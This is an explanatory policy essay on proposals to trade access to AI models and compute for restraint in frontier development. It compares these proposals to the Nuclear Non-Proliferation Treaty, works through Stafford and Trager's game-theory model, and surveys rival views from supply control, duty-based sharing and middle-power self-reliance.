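# Trading Access to AI for Restraint: Nonproliferation Bargains and Benefit-Sharing in International AI Agreements

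## What the trade would be, and the nuclear treaty it copies

A nonproliferation bargain is an agreement in which some states forgo a dangerous technology in exchange for benefits from the states that keep it. The best-known example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy. Several researchers and policy writers have proposed a similar bargain for artificial intelligence. States without leading AI companies would refrain from building the most advanced systems, and in return the states with such companies would guarantee them a share of the benefits.

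In the simplest version of the trade, a state would give up frontier development, which means training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In return, the countries that host the leading developers and control the hardware, above all the United States, would provide access to their models, computing power, technical help or money. The length of the exchange is the least settled part. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set an initial term of 25 years and left its extension to a later vote, but most AI proposals don't specify a term.

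Actual proposals depart from this simple form. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) outlined an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier development on their own territory. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that non-members could not undercut the rules. Members would accept safety regulation but would not have to stop frontier development altogether, while states that stay outside would be denied chips and cloud computing. The possible benefits O'Keefe lists include subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building skills, infrastructure and institutions, and cash.

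Other proposals follow the nuclear treaty more closely. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed an "NPT+", which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes as combining a limited spread of advanced AI with norms of use and benefit sharing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a "conditional access" arrangement, in which countries that receive models, computing power or finance would have to meet safety standards and refrain from certain kinds of development and use.

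### Training, running and holding a model

The AI models at issue consist mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes an enormous amount of text, images and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work. Inference is the use of the trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but a service for a whole country still needs large data centres. The chips and data centres used for training and inference are commonly called "compute".

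The proposed bargain depends on separating training from use, since the recipient gives up training models and gets to use models that someone else has trained. But many of the chips that run a model can also train one, so a supplier that ships chips abroad for peaceful use also ships some capacity for training. O'Keefe suggests that mechanisms built into the chips might one day prevent certain risky uses, though he calls the idea speculative.

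A country can use a foreign model through hosted access, in which the model stays on the supplier's machines and users reach it over a network. The supplier can monitor what they do and cut them off. If the supplier instead hands over the weights, the recipient can run the model on its own machines and train it further, which may remove the developer's safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies once they have spread. Hosted access is therefore the easiest benefit for a supplier to give safely, but it leaves the recipient most exposed if the supplier changes its mind.

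A handful of companies in the United States and China lead the field, largely because training requires tens of thousands of chips, large data centres, a great deal of electricity and specialist staff, all of which are expensive and scarce. In mid-2024 O'Keefe counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leading frontier developers, all American-owned, and noted that the largest cloud providers were American too. Even fewer companies control the chip supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers prefer. By O'Keefe's figures, TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company able to build the lithography machines needed to make them. The other leading developers are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which work under American export controls on advanced chips. China is trying to build a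 semiconductor industry that does not depend on American allies. If it succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to decide alone who may train a large model.

### The treaty, article by article

The nuclear bargain began with President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which he offered to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy while containing its dangers. O'Keefe credits the speech with laying the foundation for later nuclear control laws and institutions. One of those institutions, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and watch for its diversion to weapons.

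The NPT followed on 1 July 1968, when governments signed it in London, Moscow and Washington, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty has eleven articles, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It divides states into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

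Articles I and II contain the restraint. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. A forbidden transfer therefore puts both the giver and the receiver in breach.

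Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all the fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear activities. The sole purpose is to verify that none of it goes into weapons. The nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty for their own facilities. The article's second paragraph bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including non-members, unless the material comes under safeguards.

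Article IV sets out the benefits, starting with an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so are to help develop civilian nuclear energy in other member states, with consideration for poorer regions. The article sets no quantities or deadlines and names no supplier, so a state that thinks it has received too little can cite a general duty to cooperate but not a specific delivery it is owed. Article V is more exact. It promised access to peaceful nuclear explosions, then a candidate method for large excavations, at a price that would exclude research and development costs. Interest in such explosions has since faded.

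Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states offer this commitment, along with civilian help, in exchange for their special status. It requires them to negotiate but sets no timetable for reducing warheads.

Article X allows any party to withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must name those events. The same article provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend the treaty, and on 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Amending the treaty to change its two-class structure would be very hard, because Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of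 all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state.

Almost every state belongs to the treaty. Kimball and Flatoff (2026), in *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference*, count 191 parties. France and China joined only in 1992, though the treaty recognized them as nuclear-weapon states from the start. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea withdrew on 10 January 2003, by the Nuclear Museum's account, and has since tested several nuclear devices. The count of 191 still includes it because the legal status of its withdrawal is disputed. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

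### How far the comparison holds

Most parts of the treaty have a counterpart in AI proposals, but each counterpart differs in a way that would affect how it works.

| Treaty element | Counterpart in an AI bargain | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Article I: no transfer of weapons | Leading states keep dangerous weights, and the means to train such models, from spreading | Companies hold the weights, and a copy costs almost nothing |
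| Article II: no acquisition | Other states forgo frontier development | The promise covers a civilian technology as well as its military uses |
| Article III: safeguards | Inspectors or technical devices check chips and data centres | Software is hard to detect, and chips emit no radiation |
| Article IV: peaceful uses | Members receive access to models, compute and expertise | The same model can serve peaceful and harmful ends |
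| Article VI: disarmament talks | Leading states regulate or limit their own frontier development | Governments do not agree on how large the risk is |
| Article IX: the 1967 cut-off | A rule says which states may continue | No event as plain as a test explosion marks the line |
| Article X: withdrawal on notice | Members may leave after a fixed period | Suppliers can end hosted access at once, but a state that holds weights keeps them |

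Scholars dispute whether such differences spoil the comparison. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that the two technologies are too different for the lessons to carry over. She accepts most of the differences but rejects the conclusion, because many authors do not use the analogy as a template. Some use it as a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, and others as a warning about what failed. Still others cite the early plans for international control of the atom to show that governments have seriously discussed ideas as drastic as those now proposed for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it offers less support for copying the NPT's exchange, since a copied clause works only if the conditions behind it are also present.

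For this trade, the most important difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is general-purpose. O'Keefe, who favours the nuclear model, says the most glaring flaw in his comparison is that AI chips have far more benign uses than highly enriched uranium. Article II of the NPT forbids weapons, while Article IV protects all peaceful research and production, so a member can build a large nuclear industry and still keep its promise. The simplest AI bargain would forbid training frontier models for any purpose. The recipient would therefore give up part of a civilian industry and need more in return than the NPT offers. A narrower ban could let it keep more of that industry. O'Keefe would leave models that lack dangerous capabilities outside the agreement and let each member govern them as it likes.

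Any narrower ban needs a boundary, and the NPT's drafters had an unusually clear one. A nuclear explosion is a single public event, and a state either had or had not caused one before 1967, a cutoff that has needed no revision. Training a more capable AI model produces no comparable signal, so negotiators would have to rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, and O'Keefe admits that the content of the safety standards is still an open question. The best models also keep improving. A promise to stay behind them would permit more capability each time the leaders advance, while a promise to stay below a fixed level would become harder to police as better methods and cheaper chips bring that level within more states' reach.

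Private ownership complicates the suppliers' side of the trade. Article I covers weapons that governments owned, so they could bind themselves not to hand them over. AI models belong to companies, so a government that promises access to them is promising property it doesn't own. The Carnegie Endowment paper observes that these companies have little profit incentive to slow down, and that an agreement modeled on the nuclear treaty would at least have to spell out their legal responsibilities.

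Controls on AI are weaker because model weights are computer files that can be copied. Fissile material is scarce, hard to make and detectable, and a state that gives some away has less of it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who argued in 2024 for governing AI through its hardware, think the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. They also concede that chips are harder to find than radioactive material. Hatz also cites a 2023 study by Baker, who compared AI verification with the record of nuclear inspections and concluded that it might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the technical methods in advance. Both views can be right, since chip inspections could reveal a large training run and still miss a stolen or published copy of an existing model.

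The politics also differ. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the two powers cooperated in restricting supply, so countries that wanted civilian nuclear technology had nowhere else to go and accepted strict conditions. The United States and China have no such understanding on AI. A country that dislikes American terms may find a Chinese supplier that sets fewer conditions, so what it must be offered in return for restraint depends partly on what a rival will provide without asking for restraint.

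## The case for trading access for restraint

Supporters of the trade begin with the harm one state's AI development can do to others. A system that fails in use may cause damage abroad, and a close race gives every competitor a reason to hurry. A leading state may therefore do better by giving a rival part of its technology than by racing against it. The rival may also do better, since it receives advances it would otherwise have to pay for and gives up only a modest chance of coming first. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled this argument mathematically and asked when both sides would keep such a deal with no higher authority to enforce it.

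The numbers in Stafford and Trager's model illustrate a mechanism and are not real-world measurements. They also marked the text as a preliminary draft. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Stafford worked, lists the paper in its *International institutions and agreements* as a journal article but names no journal.

### Two states and an unknown threshold

In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each hold a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research brings a fixed chance of a discovery, which adds one unit to the state's stock, and a separate chance of a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse. A failure harms both states, whichever caused it.

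Knowledge yields a return in every period. The two states split the return on what they both know, and the leader keeps all of the return on what it alone knows. AI becomes transformative, meaning that it changes the strategic situation between states, at an unknown threshold above the leader's present level. Each discovery that advances the frontier has the same chance of reaching that threshold. The first state to reach it receives a prize and the other suffers a loss in every later period, and neither has any further moves.

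At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one unit of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery. Both gain knowledge while the gap between them stays the same. The laggard saves the cost of research, the leader is sure to reach the threshold first, and both avoid the failures that the laggard's research would have caused. Stafford and Trager assume that the shared knowledge carries no risk of failure for the laggard, because the leader has already tested it.

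The prospect of a race enforces the deal. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and each state goes back to acting for itself. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. It works when a state would gain less from one breach than from all the future cooperation it would lose.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

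In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, the discount factor is 0.95, meaning each state values a payoff next period at 0.95 of the same payoff now. A period of research has a 0.4 chance of yielding a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 0.1 chance of reaching the threshold, so the threshold is 25 periods away on average if only the leader does research. Whenever one state does research, each state expects to lose 0.25 through failures. A unit of knowledge returns 0.9 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

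At this discount factor, an income of 1 per period starting next period is worth 19 today (0.95 divided by 0.05). A laggard that makes a discovery gains half of 0.9, or 0.45, in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today. Research succeeds with probability 0.4, so one period of it is worth 3.42 in expectation. The cost is 1.25, which covers the research itself and the expected harm to the laggard from its own failures. Because the expected gain exceeds the cost, a laggard without a deal will keep doing research even when it is too far behind to have any real hope of winning.

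The leader is also tempted to cheat, because withholding one unit lets it keep an extra 0.45 per period, again worth 8.55. But withholding starts a race, in which the leader suffers from the laggard's failures and may lose 4 per period instead of gaining 1. How much that risk matters depends on the gap between the two.

| Gap in units | Laggard's chance of winning an all-out race | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice |
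|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 35% | defect | cooperate |
| 2 | about 24% | cooperate | cooperate |
| 3 | about 17% | cooperate | defect |

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard one unit behind has a better than one-in-three chance of winning, enough to make racing worthwhile. Two units behind, it would rather accept free knowledge than race. At a gap of three or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself, so both states race even though the laggard would have accepted a deal. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect. They report the states' choices, while the odds follow from their discovery and threshold probabilities, assuming both states do research in every period.

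Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the model, cutting the loser's cost from 4 to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged made the laggard willing to cooperate whatever the gap between the two. But the leader became unwilling to cooperate at any gap, because it no longer had enough to fear from a race.

The effect appears only when ordinary advances bring moderate returns. If the returns are low, a large enough gap between leader and laggard prevents a race, because the laggard gives up or the leader shares knowledge to help it avoid accidents. If the returns are very high, no gap prevents one, since both sides gain too much from defecting. In an AI bargain, a leader therefore has the strongest motive to offer benefits to states that could plausibly catch up. It has much less reason to offer them to a country with no frontier developer, unless accidents or misuse there would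 do serious harm abroad.

### Why shared knowledge can outlast cash

The leader could instead pay the laggard cash to stay out of the race. A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments sometimes work, but they can fail because cash transfers no knowledge, so the gap between the two widens with every discovery. As it widens, the laggard's threat to race weakens and the leader is willing to pay less. At some gap the laggard would stay out even without payments, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying one step earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, including the first. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always punish a breach.

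Stafford and Trager found that knowledge has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the threshold is far off. Under other assumptions, either only cash works or both do.

Hosted access is the benefit that a supplier can most safely give, but the argument that sharing outlasts payment lends little support to a bargain built on it, because that argument applies to transferred know-how. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access in a footnote, as another way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. A state that uses a foreign model over a network may become richer, but it does not learn to build one, so its ability to resume the race would decline much as it does under cash payments.

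In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption in two extensions. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, though it cannot openly use what it finds, and a failure would expose it. For some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, it does better by being honest even without inspectors, for instance when the threshold is many periods away or failures are likely or costly. In the second extension, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has discovered anything. The leader then hands over one unit on a fixed schedule, and a missed delivery ends the deal. Bad luck can also end it, because a leader that has made no discoveries for a long time may have nothing left to give and will appear to be cheating. Each extension is a demanding test because one side cannot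 observe the other's research at all, but neither covers the case where both sides lack that information.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two players, but a laggard that can get comparable technology from someone else has less to lose by breaking its promise to the leader. A country that could switch from an American supplier to a Chinese one would be in this position. As evidence from outside the model, Stafford and Trager cite the NPT, but they acknowledge that the treaty involved many states and a weapon that already existed.

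Negotiators would also have trouble measuring the gap. Stafford and Trager do not study how to count units of knowledge, though they suggest that a leader might release all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a later model of AI restraint with a leader and a follower, measures the gap in time. The follower starts six months behind, and the leader's margin is how many months it could halt and still be ahead. Time is easier to picture than abstract units, but an outsider would still have to estimate the capability of models that companies haven't released.

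The end of the game is the hardest part for the laggard to accept. The leader does not share the discovery that reaches the threshold. In the worked case, the laggard then loses 4 in every later period, a loss worth 76 at that moment, and can no longer punish the leader. It agrees to the deal only because, without it, it would probably have suffered the same loss after paying for its own research. The deal gives it no claim on the most valuable technology, and a government that took this prospect seriously could well demand one.

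The model also leaves out effects on anyone outside the two states. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban on some research may be better for humanity for the most dangerous technologies, while slower progress on others could leave the rest of the world worse off.

### What the policy proposals would have states give up

Three proposals from 2024 describe institutions for trading access to AI for restraint. Most of their terms concern regulation and export controls, and only one part of one proposal would have a rival stop developing certain advanced systems.

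O'Keefe treats benefit sharing in Chips for Peace as compensation for the burdens of the other two commitments. He expects AI to favour the countries that develop it first and to make catching up harder, so poorer states would gain something they would not get from the market. He also sees a strategic advantage for the United States, because a credible promise of shared prosperity would compete with China-led development programmes. Given that competition, he concludes that the benefits must be ambitious and that recipients should help design them from the start.

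A member would give up the freedom to host a frontier developer that ignores the common safety standards. O'Keefe does not expect governments to let an international body regulate their companies directly, so the body would publish standards and each state would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, and other members would conduct reviews. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe writes that this works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. He concedes that governments may go easy on their national champions, or start building frontier systems themselves for security reasons.

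O'Keefe also warns that a badly designed benefit could undo the agreement. If a member could leave and keep the chips and weights it had received, sharing would help it become the rival that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Benefits should therefore be useful to members that comply and do little for those that defect. Stafford and Trager's mechanism depends on the opposite condition, because the leader keeps its word only while the laggard can still race. A bargain that leaves the recipient unable to race protects the supplier if the recipient defects, but leaves the recipient unprotected if the supplier does. None of the three proposals resolves this conflict.

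Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more heavily on the supply of chips. He proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguards, check whether states follow them, and promote access to AI. Members of a supporting Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A compliant state could buy the chips and use them for frontier training under the agency's safeguards, but it would give up unregulated and secret training runs. Although Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, he takes its central rule from the export condition in Article III of the NPT, and the agreement has no general counterpart to the renunciation in Article II.

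Belfield's case rests on the small number of companies needed to enforce the rule. He reports that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Stockpiling chips would not help a state for long, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. He would begin with a registry that tracks chips from the factory to the data centre, which at first would need reports from only six companies. Audits and security features on the chips would come next, and exporters would withhold chips from states outside the agency only after those were in place.

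Belfield thinks chip-making countries would take part because they would not want a "compute haven", the counterpart of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules with chips they had supplied. Importing countries would take part to keep their access. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that critics could fault it, like the NPT, for dividing the world unfairly. It could also antagonise China, although he notes that it would give China a way to get existing export controls relaxed, which it now lacks. Another weakness is that the scheme assumes frontier AI will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says it would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, broke that link.

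Michel Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, comes closest to the simple form of the trade. He looks for ways the United States could use AI benefits, such as money or monitored access to private frontier models, to obtain commitments from other states. The aim is either to draw states into a safety coalition like O'Keefe's or to secure the American lead, so that American developers can slow down for safety work without being overtaken. A rival would promise to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal model weights, and might receive narrow AI models for defence in return. Allies would help protect the chip supply and tighten export controls in exchange for money or military protection. Justen sketches these exchanges but does not propose a specific treaty.

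Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough to secure the largest concession. He distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from "power-sharing", which makes the recipient substantially stronger, for example by giving it model weights or a veto over important decisions about frontier AI. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China could fear that the United States would take the lead, break its promises and leave it with little in return for its restraint. Justen thinks only a credible share of power might overcome this fear. Even that may fail late in the race, since a state with a decisive technological advantage could break any promise without consequences. Stafford and Trager's laggard faces the same problem once the leader reaches the threshold.

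Rewarding restraint could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Justen points out that states might speed up their AI programmes to have something to trade. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, the leader offers a rival nothing when the gap between them is three but makes an offer when it is two, which gives the rival a reason to catch up.

### Proposals from late 2026

The debate has since turned towards limits that would bind the leaders too. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years on training new frontier models. Two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group write in Mint's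 *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that states would also phase out older training chips while continuing to profit from the use of approved models.

Every state, including the United States and China, would give up frontier training under this plan, so it would not require a permanent class of states with special permission. The chips would also be useful in narrower bargains, because a supplier could export them without exporting much training capacity. But manufacturers would have to make them at scale, and the group admits that rapid turnover among frontier models has so far limited their commercial appeal. A pause would make the chips more attractive, because the approved models would stay in use longer.

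Other recent work relies more on pressure or self-interest than on offering benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts from an agreement between China and NATO members, and expects them to press the remaining states to sign. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies and asks when they would slow down without government intervention. In the restrained pattern it examines, the leading company stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits for safety work or its rival to catch up. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI called on 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

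Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reject the idea that Beijing would accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual slowdown. If they are right about Beijing, the United States has the most reason to offer benefits to China, the state with the best chance of catching up, but China is also the state least likely to give up the race in exchange for access alone.

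## Three rival views: control the supply, share as a duty, build at home

The bargain assumes that a state may agree to restraint in exchange for something, and that access to AI is a suitable thing to offer. Writers in three other camps disagree. Some would control the supply of chips so tightly that a state's consent hardly matters. Others hold that rich countries owe poorer ones access and so have no right to demand restraint in return. A third group sees dependence on another country's models as the danger and wants governments to build their own. Few of these writers discuss a nonproliferation bargain by name, so most of their objections to it have to be inferred from their own proposals.

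### Control the supply

The case for control begins with holdouts, the states that never join an agreement, because a bargain restrains only those that accept its terms. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that a single refusal could be fatal. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In a post on what would happen if only some countries agreed to a halt, the group argues that a coalition holding the chips, chip factories and cloud services could still stop the rest.

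The group has also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have every member halt, including the United States and China. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. Members would also stop research that makes training much more efficient, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds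 each year.

States outside the agreement would find it hard to buy chips. Members could normally sell to one another, but the treaty body would by default block sales to non-members. Chips they already owned would gradually wear out. If a state still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

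The draft offers members few benefits. It contains no fund or counterpart to Article IV of the NPT, and it gives members no right to use models that others have trained. Members could keep, buy and run chips under inspection without fear of attack, which Scher and colleagues describe as a positive incentive to join. They also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, and an early stage in which countries might pool resources instead of running separate programmes. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, would pay the regular budget.

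In its post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and that poorer members would receive technical help, with richer ones paying part of their costs. The group expects access to American and Chinese technology to be a major incentive for countries that already own many chips. Even this plan for control therefore includes a trade, although the draft treaty does not guarantee most of it. A country with few chips would have little reason to sign, because it would be accepting inspections in return for permission to run hardware it doesn't have, and it could rent monitored chips in member countries without joining. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals only as an option.

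In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of supply control that does not require the leading states to halt. Governments would track AI chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models. These measures are meant mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. To restrain rival great powers, the paper relies on the threat that each would sabotage another's bid for dominance.

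Scher and colleagues would also object to a trade modeled on the NPT because it would let the leaders continue developing AI. They reject racing ahead while slowing one's opponents, since nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. On that view, a bargain that stopped every country except the United States would leave the main danger in place.

Controlling the supply still requires some consent, because the coalition needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and they admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Enforcement against everyone else is also uncertain. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and they concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea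 from building nuclear weapons.

### Share as a duty

The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the United Nations' annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, or receive standards they had little part in writing. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, hoped that AI would widen access to knowledge but warned that bad governance could leave poorer countries dependent on others' technology and rules.

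The number of delegations is evidence of how much attention AI now receives, but not of what governments would agree to. The leaders quoted by The Straits Times wanted more influence over the rules and a fairer share of the gains, and none of them offered to give up AI development in return. President Donald Trump, whose country would be the main supplier in most versions of the trade, told the same gathering that the dangers were vastly overblown. A government that believes this has no safety reason to offer other countries anything in exchange for restraint.

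The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. They contrast two inventions. A family of London surgeons kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while Volvo let other carmakers copy its 1959 seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five grounds for the entitlement:

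- human rights
- the duty to do good
- the luck of where a person is born
- the common stock of knowledge on which inventors draw
- injustice in the world economy

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human-rights argument draws on Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed that clause because they regarded access to science as a condition of economic development. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a claim to a technology when they need it to secure basic goods such as health, food or education, and may also have one when it is merely the best feasible way to provide those goods.

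If individuals hold this claim, a trade for restraint is flawed because patients and pupils lose out if their government refuses the deal or breaks it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the control of risks as a separate question, so a supplier could presumably still withhold dangerous capabilities. They also recognise that the human-rights argument is limited, because most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary to secure human rights, it is unclear who owes the duty, and the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met. They rely on their other four arguments to extend the claim. The human-rights argument alone may support a claim to AI that predicts floods, but hardly one to the most capable model on the market.

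Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more concerned with who controls the technology. They expect benefit sharing, as it is currently developing, to strengthen the United States and China. Like foreign aid, it lets powerful states win influence, but middle powers provide less in AI resources than they do in aid, so recipients have fewer alternatives. They accept that working with the United States may bring near-term results, but warn that it could leave poorer countries with little autonomy. By this standard, trading access for restraint would look worse than an ordinary gift, because the recipient would also give up a way of becoming independent.

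These two forms of the duty argument have different implications for restraint. A country that never trains a frontier model could still receive everything Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think its people deserve, if access is generous and comes without political conditions. That would not satisfy Wagner, or Wiaterek and Snoeij, because the country would still be using technology that others designed and control.

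A duty also needs someone to enforce it. Wiaterek and Snoeij acknowledge that appeals to justice barely influence decisions, and they suggest looking for countries with enough leverage to make demands. Their example is India, OpenAI's second-largest market, which might insist on better terms for poorer countries and on the means to develop frontier AI locally. This is still bargaining, but India would be offering access to its market instead of a promise to hold back.

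### Build at home or with allies

The third view appeals mainly to middle powers, states with wealth or industrial leverage but no top-tier frontier developer. In June 2026, after Washington cut foreign users off from leading American models, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimated in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) that a group of democracies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He concludes that a country needs its own frontier model, however much it costs, if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too unpredictable to rely on.

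Leicht names the European Union, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would join reliably because they need American security guarantees. The members would own a company run by leading researchers and commit most of the money in advance, so a government that left could not take its share back.

| Cost | Leicht's estimate (billions of dollars) |
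|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his chip and data-centre figures could be far off, though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match such sums, but that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will change little. Leicht's project would not have to match all five companies, since he compares it to the planned computing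 capacity of one major American developer, on the grounds that it would have few customers to serve in its early years.

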